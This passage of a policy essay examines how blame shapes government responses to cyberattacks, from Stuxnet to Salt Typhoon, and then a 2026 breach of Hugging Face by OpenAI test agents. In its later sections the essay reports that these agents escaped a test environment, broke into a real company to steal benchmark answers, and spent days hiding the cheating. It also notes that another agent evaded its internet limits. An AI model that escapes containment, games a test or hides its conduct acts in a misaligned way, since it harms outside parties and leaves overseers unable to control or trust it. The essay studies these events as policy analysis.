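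## Cyberattacks: Stuxnet, WannaCry, SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon

No American company had a part in the attacks that Haig accused the Soviet Union of backing. Cyberattacks are usually different. The attacker is often a foreign state, but it gets in through software that a private company wrote or a network that a private company runs. Double blame is therefore common. (The same problem arises when foreign hackers use an American company's AI model.)

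In the worked example, the government that blamed both the foreign rival and the technology kept moving fast but adopted licensing rules. Cyberattacks show whether real governments respond similarly.

They are also harder to score, because the technology is both a weapon and an ordinary commercial product. Here, acceleration means more money or freedom for a government's own hacking, the closest equivalent to a weapons programme. Restriction means binding security rules for companies, or limits on the government's hacking. Spending on better defences counts as neither.

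Iran's response to Stuxnet looks most like the nuclear cases. Stuxnet was a malicious program, discovered in 2010, that is thought to have destroyed about a thousand uranium centrifuges at Natanz by making them spin at the wrong speeds. Iranian officials blamed the United States and Israel. Most outside experts agree, although neither government has admitted building the program. One Iranian commander also accused Siemens, the German company whose control equipment the program attacked. Iran set up a cyber defence command and, in 2012, a Supreme Council of Cyberspace. American prosecutors later charged Iranians working for the Revolutionary Guards with attacking American banks between 2011 and 2013. Iran blamed its rivals and then built up its cyber forces, but it had started building them up before Stuxnet was discovered. Hackers calling themselves the Iranian Cyber Army had disrupted Twitter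 in December 2009, and that year's election protests had given the government a separate reason to want control of the internet.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware began locking files on computers and displaying demands for payment to release them. It hit more than 300,000 machines in 150 countries, according to CyberScoop's *White House blames North Korea for WannaCry ransomware outbreak*. British hospitals had to turn patients away. The public and the government learned of the attack at almost the same time, so it fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event better than most spying campaigns do.

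Within days of the WannaCry attack, people could blame several parties. Security researchers noticed that WannaCry resembled earlier North Korean programs. It spread using an exploit, a technique for taking advantage of a software flaw, that had been stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The flaw was in Microsoft's Windows, and many organisations had not installed the fix Microsoft released in March. The digital rights group EFF described the background to the attack as a "complex and collective failure".

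Microsoft accepted in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, published within days of the outbreak, that technology firms had the "first responsibility" for such problems and that customers had to keep their systems up to date. It was harsher about governments that collect software flaws for their own use and do not report them, and compared the theft from the NSA to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military. It repeated its call for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report flaws to the companies that could fix them.

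Microsoft had first proposed the convention in February, three months before WannaCry, and the attack gave it another argument for the proposal. The company also had an obvious interest in drawing attention to the NSA, because the flaw was in its own product. That does not make its criticism wrong, since the NSA had built the exploit and lost control of it, much as the American government had built the bomb that caused the Castle Bravo fallout.

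Some members of Congress agreed with Microsoft. On 17 May, five days after the attack began, a bipartisan group introduced the PATCH Act. American agencies already had a procedure for deciding whether to report a newly discovered flaw or keep it for spying. The bill would have put that procedure into law, made the Department of Homeland Security chair of the review board and added outside oversight, but it would not have forced agencies to report every flaw. Ted Lieu, a Democratic sponsor in the House, argued that "one nation's cyber weapon is everyone else's vulnerability" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Bipartisan, Bicameral Lawmakers Introduce Bill To Enhance Cybersecurity, Promote Transparency*). According to ProPublica's *S.1157* (2017), the Senate bill went to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it and went no further.

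The Trump administration did a smaller part of the same job without a law when it published the rules of the procedure, known as the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, on 15 November. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* attributes the decision to criticism after major attacks that allegedly exploited flaws the government had withheld. The criticism was older than WannaCry. The Obama administration had revamped the process in 2014, and News India Times' *Trump administration pulls back curtain on secretive cybersecurity process* describes years of complaints that it was too secretive. The new charter named the agencies on the review board and promised that any flaw they kept secret would be reconsidered regularly. The NSA still provided the board's secretariat. The charter made the procedure easier to scrutinise but hardly limited the government's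 hacking.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, explained why the administration would go no further. Reporting every flaw, he wrote, would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament" (statement reproduced in Sauter, 2017, *Document*). He argued that other countries would keep looking for flaws and that the United States could not see which ones they had found, so the flaws it reported would probably not be the ones its enemies were using. McMahon had made a similar objection to an unverified promise not to build the hydrogen bomb. Joyce's argument was about rival countries in general, since the United States had not yet officially blamed anyone for WannaCry.

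A month later, on 19 December, the homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, announced at a White House briefing that the North Korean government had directed the attack. He called the attack reckless and said that victims who paid did not get their files back. He did not mention the NSA in his opening statement, though eWeek reported that reporters asked about the US government's role in making the attack possible.

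A reporter also asked what consequences North Korea would face for the attack. Bossert replied that Trump had already used "just about every lever you can use" short of starving its people. Heavy sanctions had left the United States few other ways to punish North Korea, so Bossert turned to American companies. He praised Microsoft and Facebook for disrupting North Korean hackers and asked firms to share more information with the government. Jeanette Manfra of the Department of Homeland Security said this cooperation was entirely voluntary, but that the department planned to intervene directly with companies when necessary. Neither official announced a new rule for software makers. In September 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry and other attacks, which punished the rival without changing either score.

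The clearest acceleration came in August 2018, when Trump replaced an Obama-era directive that had required several agencies to review offensive cyber operations. Pulse Nigeria's *Trump loosens secretive restraints on ordering cyberattacks* quotes his national security adviser, John Bolton, telling reporters the next month that "our hands are not as tied as they were in the Obama administration". The replacement came fifteen months after WannaCry and eight months after Washington blamed North Korea for the attack, well within Birkland's two-year period.

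WannaCry probably had little to do with the decision to loosen limits on U.S. cyber weapons. An official gave other reasons, including support for military operations and the deterrence of election interference and intellectual property theft, according to Alexander (2018), in *Trump loosens limits on when U.S. can deploy cyber weapons*. The same official said that Bolton had begun working to remove the directive after taking office in April. CyberScoop reported that lawmakers had been asking for a more aggressive policy and that some security officials had been pushing for months to overturn the directive. In remarks published by The American Presidency Project, Bolton linked the change to a law that singled out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Washington Times (2019) later cited the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the interference in the 2016 election as examples of what his policies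 were meant to prevent. Years of blaming rivals may well have helped to remove the limits, but it is hard to attribute the change to any one attack.

Britain's record is no better evidence of the effect of blame. In May 2018 it introduced binding security rules for essential services, including health care, but these implemented a 2016 European directive. Both countries were already preparing most of their later policy when WannaCry struck.

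### SolarWinds

In December 2020, American companies and officials discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to network-management software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. About 18,000 customers had received the updates. The hackers chose far fewer to spy on, and officials later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among them.

Suspicion fell on Russia almost at once. In a blog post reported in Axios' *Microsoft president* (2020), Brad Smith of Microsoft described the operation as effectively "an attack on the United States". This put the blame abroad, although the attackers had entered their victims' networks through an American supplier. In February 2021, in testimony published in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Strengthening the Nation’s Cybersecurity*, Smith also urged the country to "encourage and sometimes even require" companies to share information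 about attacks, a responsibility he said was especially important for technology firms.

President Joe Biden responded separately to Russia and to the weaknesses in software security. In April 2021 his administration formally blamed the Russian foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds hack, imposed sanctions on Russian technology companies and expelled ten diplomats. It also cited election interference and other Russian actions as reasons for the penalties. In May Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which required federal agencies to improve their own defences and to buy software only from companies that followed secure development practices.

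The sanctions punished Russia for spying but did not fix the weaknesses it had used. The executive order was meant to make the next intrusion harder, whoever attempted it. A president cannot impose a general software law alone, so the order set rules for government purchasing. Companies had to follow these rules to sell to the government, but others could ignore them, so they count as a limited restriction.

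The order had other causes besides SolarWinds. The government's standards agency had published a framework for secure software development in April 2020, eight months before anyone discovered the intrusion. Criminals also forced the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supply line, five days before Biden signed the order. That attack added pressure, but officials had been preparing it since February. The Russian operation gave the administration a strong reason to require what the framework already recommended.

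The rules then took a long time to arrive. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how the president's policies are carried out, told federal agencies to collect a statement from each software supplier confirming that it used certain secure practices. According to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*, the White House approved the standard form only in March 2024, more than three years after the intrusion was discovered. Suppliers vouched for themselves, so an honest but mistaken company could sign the form and still have insecure software.

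The Trump administration dismantled the system in stages. It first withdrew Biden's instruction to write the form into the federal procurement regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On 23 January 2026 OMB cancelled the requirement itself. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint that Biden had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". OMB also objected that the policy neglected insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs.

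Some in the industry disagreed about the burden. Writing for the software security group SAFECode in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner said the group had not found the form especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's framework. Lipner thought any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements. His view is weaker evidence about the burden on small suppliers, which are less likely to have such a programme.

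OMB ended the government-wide requirement less than two years after the attestation form came into use, and each agency now decides what to ask of its suppliers. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) both describe this as a move away from a single government-wide standard. Agencies may still ask for the old form, so some suppliers may notice little difference. OMB's memorandum did not revoke Executive Order 14028, and the framework the form was based on is still available.

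The executive order had also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents. In 2024 the board blamed a break-in at Microsoft's email service on both hackers linked to China and the avoidable errors by Microsoft that let them succeed. Smith (2024), in *Microsoft’s Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, acknowledged the board's work and told a congressional committee how the company was responding. But the board could only recommend changes, and in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon.

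Regulators had little more success holding SolarWinds itself responsible. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its security chief, accusing them of misleading investors about its defences. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the agency dropped the rest in November 2025.

### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal revealed that Chinese hackers, whom investigators called Salt Typhoon, had broken into American internet providers. The hackers had accessed records of phone calls and, in some companies, the systems that carry out court-approved wiretaps. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications companies, later said the campaign had affected at least eight American companies and dozens of countries.

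The Salt Typhoon hackers used publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses", according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). This made it easier to blame the carriers along with China, because a company can fix a known flaw.

On 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office, the commission concluded that a 1994 wiretap law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, required carriers to protect their networks from hackers. It was explicitly responding to Salt Typhoon, according to *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) from EPIC, a privacy group that supported the decision. The commission based its conclusion on the law's requirement that carriers ensure interceptions within their "switching premises" happen only with proper authority. It said that carriers would probably fail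 in this duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and using multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity.

The ruling took effect at once. The commission also proposed detailed rules that would have required a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators, to write and follow plans for managing cybersecurity risks. Companies would have had to certify each year that they had such a plan, SecurityWeek reported. The commission had proposed similar plans in 2022 for companies that carry emergency alerts, and after Salt Typhoon it extended the idea to most of the industry.

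The commission's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, presented the measures as a defence against foreign enemies. In a statement quoted in TV Tech's *Incoming FCC Chair Carr Blasts Agency’s Response to Salt Typhoon Cyberattacks*, she argued that the United States had to "adapt and reinforce our defenses" as those enemies' capabilities advanced. She wanted rules even though the intelligence agencies were still working out the extent of the attack. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner and her incoming replacement, voted against the ruling. He said that no intelligence official had encouraged him to support it and that he had heard it would discourage companies from cooperating.

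In February, three trade associations representing wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the commission to withdraw the ruling. It did so on 20 November 2025 by two votes to one, along party lines, as Bloomberg Law's *FCC Rescinds Biden-Era Cyber Rule Meant to Address Salt Typhoon* (2025) reported. The ruling had lasted ten months. The proposed rules never took effect because the commission had not published them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the public comment period had never begun.

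The new majority gave legal and practical reasons. It thought the law covered only a carrier's switching premises, while the January ruling had covered whole networks. It also cited court decisions that limit "interception" to communications in transit, which would leave out stored data. And it argued that the commission could enforce the wiretap law only through rules adopted after public comment. These objections are serious, since the statute does refer to switching premises, but no court has settled the question. Gomez (2025), the lone dissenter, maintained in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that the law required carriers to protect their networks and that the commission could implement that requirement.

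The majority's practical objections were that the ruling was vague and treated every carrier alike, whatever its size or risk. The majority preferred voluntary cooperation. In October the trade associations had told the commission that carriers were fixing known flaws faster, reviewing who had access to their systems and sharing more information. Carriers had done this "where practical and commensurate with the risk", which left each company to decide how much to do. The commission would not penalize carriers that ignored the promises.

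The associations also used the rival's strength as an argument against regulation. They said the Chinese hackers had "unlimited resources" and that private companies could not defend themselves alone. The FCC repeated this in its order. Manfra had also said of WannaCry that no company could stand up to a state by itself. The point has some force for the most sophisticated attacks, but it is a poor excuse for leaving known flaws open, because a company can fix those without matching the Chinese government's resources.

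Blaming a rival can thus protect domestic companies by making an intrusion look unavoidable. Gomez blamed the same culprit but drew the opposite conclusion, calling Salt Typhoon a "wake-up call" about how little companies had to lose by leaving their networks weak. She argued that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop hackers working for a state. She also noted that the majority had declined her proposal to write clearer rules with public comment. That weakens the argument about procedure, because if the January commission's haste had been the main problem, the new commission could have dropped the ruling and kept working on the proposed rules.

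In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the trade associations welcomed the decision and said it lets companies keep the agility they need to deal with complex threats. The commission kept some regulation. In August it had required companies with licences for undersea cables to write and carry out cybersecurity plans. It had also acted against testing laboratories under Chinese control and moved to tighten its limits on Chinese equipment. According to Gomez, none of these measures would have prevented Salt Typhoon.

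American policy also became somewhat more aggressive. In December 2024 Michael Waltz, the incoming national security adviser, said in a television interview about the hacks that the United States should start "going on offense". A budget law in July 2025 included $1 billion for offensive cyber operations by the military command responsible for the Pacific. The money fits the claim about blaming a rival, but it was part of a broad military build-up against China, and Salt Typhoon was only one of many disputes between the two countries.

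### Defensive rules and how long they lasted

Rival blame can lead a government to regulate its own companies. After both SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon, officials named a foreign state and used its attack to justify new duties for American firms. These cases contradict the strong form of the claim unless they count only as double blame, and then the strong form would explain very little about cyberattacks. After WannaCry, officials blamed North Korea, praised Microsoft, and asked companies for voluntary help without imposing new duties. Three cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that new rules for companies are more likely when officials blame the companies as well as the rival. Survey experiments can test this more directly.

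Opponents also cannot easily call such rules a concession to the enemy, which is how Joyce described reporting every software flaw. Making a telephone company change its default passwords gives the rival nothing and may keep it out of the network. But the rules cost money, and companies have good reason to oppose them.

Neither set of rules survived the next administration. The party in power had changed, but officials still blamed the same foreign state, so that blame cannot explain why the rules were dropped. Rosenworcel and Carr both blamed China for Salt Typhoon, and Carr opposed the ruling before he had the votes to withdraw it. The parties disagreed about how much responsibility the carriers bore, but Carr's Republican colleagues had long favoured lighter regulation of the industry, so their view of the carriers may have followed from the policy they preferred.

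Rules against a rival's own products have lasted longer. In 2017 the Trump administration removed software from the Russian company Kaspersky from federal networks, and Congress then wrote the ban into law. The Biden administration extended it to most American customers in 2024. Much of the cost of such bans falls on a foreign company with little influence in Congress, whereas domestic companies bear much of the cost of security requirements and can lobby against them.

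The legal form of the rules probably mattered too. OMB could cancel the software form with a memorandum because a memorandum had created it, and the commission could withdraw its own ruling by a vote. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies in critical industries to report serious cyberattacks, much as Smith had suggested after SolarWinds. An administration cannot repeal that law by itself, but it can delay the rules that the law needs to take effect. In the autumn of 2025 the government still had not issued them and was aiming for May 2026.

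## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: an attack by an American company's own AI agents

People blamed each of those cyberattacks at least partly on a foreign state. In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is an AI program that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human supervision.) The agents belonged to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and no government had sent them. Hugging Face announced the breach five days before OpenAI identified itself as the source, so people first reacted without knowing who was behind the attack, then reacted again once they knew it was an American company.

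### The breach

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must find and exploit flaws in software. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work. The agents were not supposed to have open internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw that allowed them to get it, guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to take them.

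Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating.

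The damage was small. According to Hugging Face's timeline, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents read five customer datasets, all apparently connected to hacking tests, and some records of search queries. The breach counts as a potential focusing event mainly because it suggested greater harm could follow.

OpenAI seems to have learned of its role late, though it said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report of 24 July by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, cited people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed the hack only after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI. Two of these people said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after reading Hugging Face's announcement. An OpenAI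 spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

If Reuters was right, OpenAI had only a few days to prepare an explanation. It might have had little choice but to name itself, since the victim and the FBI already knew about the attack.

### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, named no company or country. It said an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, and that nobody yet knew which AI model powered it. Hugging Face thought the attacker might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely downloadable model that had none. It had reported the incident to law enforcement.

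Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, still assumed that people were behind the attack. He told Fortune that the company had probably caught it "before the initiating humans were put in the loop", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, Hugging Face's original account blamed an outside agentic product, a description that fits a criminal or a foreign spy as well as OpenAI.

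No official is known to have publicly accused a foreign state during those five days. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack. The article mentioned state-backed hackers only to say that they, like criminals, were developing similar tools.

China still became part of the discussion. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, including one from a leading American company, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. It then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, had released a powerful model, Kimi K3, days before, and many people in Washington were already worried about China's progress in AI.

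David Sacks, formerly President Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, saw the episode as a reason to loosen restrictions on American models. Forlini reported his argument that limiting them on tasks that Chinese models handled without trouble was "only making ourselves less competitive". Sacks went further than Hugging Face, which had written in its announcement that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

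His argument relied on a comparison with a Chinese product that had helped the defenders, so it didn't depend on blaming China for the attack. People can therefore cite competition with a rival to argue for acceleration during a crisis, even if nobody thinks the rival caused it.

### After OpenAI identified itself

OpenAI's statement shifted the discussion, and by 22 July the incident was stirring debate about the need for stronger guardrails on AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Two days earlier, Sacks had complained that guardrails were too strong, but he meant the filters that had blocked the examination of malicious code. The new concern was mostly about containing and controlling agents.

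Helen Toner, the executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted OpenAI to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) pointed out that the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, while an American company's model, running on American chips, had done the damage; such a ban would not have prevented the breach.

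The case against OpenAI grew stronger in September, when an independent researcher found that its agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI had already disclosed part of this activity, and it accepted that "some early signals" should have led to an earlier response. The missed warning resembles the one from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant that never reached Three Mile Island.

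Hugging Face was conciliatory. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Delangue said on 21 July he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" at OpenAI. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that on 25 July he called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources to build cyber defences. TechSpot noted that he was not suing the company.

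Delangue favoured the same remedy regardless of who was responsible. On 20 July, when he thought unknown humans had started the attack, he wanted defenders to have powerful open-source AI. On 21 July, when he knew the attacking agents were OpenAI's, he said that safety would come from "broad access to AI for every defender". His company's business is open-source AI, so he had reasons to favour this policy long before the breach.

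Schneier wrote on 3 August that if a Chinese company's model had done the same thing, "this would be an international crisis". He also asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet and led to the conviction of the student who wrote it.

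Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that hacking laws usually require prosecutors to prove human intent. OpenAI intended to run a test, and nobody has shown that anyone there wanted its agents to enter another company's systems. Intent would also be in doubt if the same accident happened in a Chinese laboratory, but American officials would have less reason to believe the laboratory when it said the breach was unintended.

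The change of tone after 21 July is consistent with the claim that attribution shapes the response, but it could have another cause. People learned from OpenAI's statement who had built the agents, and also that the agents had escaped from a closed environment and attacked a real company to cheat on a test. That behaviour might have increased support for restrictions whoever had built them.

### Bills in Congress

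Two House bills followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had sponsored the PATCH Act after WannaCry, introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the breach.

The bill would require certain companies to keep the ability to stop their AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The company would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order the company to slow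 down or shut down the system. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day.

Yet the bill might not apply to a breach like the one that prompted it. It covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents began their attack inside a structured test. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave.) The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI had offered one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to outside customers, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to a research model for internal use.

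The second bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require developers of the most advanced models to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations review their work. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because it covers internal use, the bill fits the breach more closely than Lieu's does.

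But the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had drafted most of it before the breach, which gave them a vivid example of a problem they had already decided to address. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That draft already included published safety plans, twice-yearly outside audits, incident reports and fines of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

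The FRONTIER Act would also remove some existing restrictions. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, including audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed overriding only state laws that protected people less well than the federal rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the beginning of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

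In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make the Department of Energy set up a programme for testing advanced AI (S. 2938). A year later they asked Senate leaders for a vote on it, writing that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

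Lawmakers proposed other bills after the breach. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited Hugging Face when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their bill would have the government's standards agency write guidance on tracking and controlling agents. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a much stricter bill, which would ban superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people or could overpower them.

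| Proposal | Main restriction | Origin | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown capability and federal orders to stop | Introduced two days after OpenAI's statement | House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency suspension | Draft published five weeks before the breach | Trahan rewriting it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal testing of advanced AI | Introduced ten months before the breach | Not passed |
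| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for tracking and controlling agents | Announced seven weeks after OpenAI's statement | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence | Announced six weeks after OpenAI's statement | Not passed |

None of these bills had become law by early December. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI on 4 December, there was still no clear consensus on which ideas might be included in a final bill.

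The breach was also only one of the pressures on Congress. By September, AI companies had disclosed several other attacks by their own models. An Anthropic researcher had resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. Solender linked the burst of bipartisan activity that month to warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Hugging Face breach may have made those warnings easier to believe, but nobody can say how many of the bills would have been introduced without it.

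### Liability, investigations and company pauses

Hawley chaired the 30 September Senate hearing at which Painter spoke. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that he compared AI agents to any other dangerous product and argued that "the people who made it" should be responsible for the harm. He planned a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. By mid-November, Crowell & Moring had listed a similar proposal from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat.

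Ohm told the senators that existing law might be enough to hold a company accountable. Victims could sue for negligence or a defective product, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices. He still wanted Congress to write a clearer law, with strict liability for the worst harms, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

The day before the congressional hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law. According to Liu, the group asked for an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Such an order would be a binding restriction, but the suit is still pending.

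A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach can't have prompted it. An inquiry also does not restrict anyone until the agency takes action.

State legislatures were ahead of Congress. By September, California, New York and Illinois had laws on the safety of the most advanced models. California and New York had passed theirs before July, so the breach cannot be the only reason the states acted.

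OpenAI itself imposed the actual halts. It deactivated the research prototype involved in the breach and accepted tighter controls that slowed its research. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after another agent evaded limits on internet access. These pauses count as restriction because work stopped. But OpenAI could end them whenever it chose, and it had used the same remedy before. The day before it admitted responsibility for the breach, it described pausing an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

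### The White House and the China argument

The strongest federal action against American AI companies in 2026 came in June, a month before the breach, when the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The administration had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. It lifted the export controls by the end of June. Trump had also signed an order inviting, but not requiring, companies to submit new models for government review before release.

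The government took no comparable action against OpenAI after its agents attacked a real company. On 14 September, Trump rejected the calls for new rules, writing that the danger of AI destroying humanity was a "hoax". In the same post, which Solender linked to, he said that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. But two months earlier, as Chatham House noted, Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, although that did not commit China to slowing down.

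On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord made each company responsible for developing its technology safely and described layers of internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it was voluntary, and the Associated Press reported that he had encouraged "self-policing". The accord does not count as a restriction under the rule used for earlier cases, which excludes promises that cannot be enforced.

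Five days later, Trump announced a new body to go with the accord, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). A new office does not by itself add money or computing power, so it counts as acceleration only if it gives political backing to building AI faster, the policy Trump had defended in September.

Several senators made the argument about China at the hearing on 30 September. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, warned that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared some of the worry. He saw policymakers as "between a rock and a hard place", because American safeguards might put the country at a disadvantage if China did not adopt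 similar ones.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China would behave as they expected. He asked why a government that tightly controls the internet and social media would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. His point is reasonable for agents that threaten the Chinese state. It is a weaker reply to the fear of losing a lead, because China could strictly control its agents and still build more capable models.

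Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, thought the United States could have guardrails and remain competitive, but he accepted that restricting American companies alone would help China. He therefore called for international rules in CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*, and argued that China should want them because a cyberattack by autonomous agents threatened it too. He saw the same problem among American firms, which were asking for regulation because none wanted to adopt guardrails that its competitors could ignore.

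This argument predated the breach. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trump had ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, partly to keep pace with China. The senators could use the argument without blaming China for the attack on Hugging Face.

In the worked example, maker blame made the cautious pace look better by tripling the government's estimate of the odds of an accident. But if the government had already believed, before any crisis, that its odds of falling behind were twice the original figures, then after maker blame the expected loss would be 22 units for moving fast and 26 for moving slowly, the same as under double blame. A long rivalry can thus have the same effect as blaming the rival for the event.

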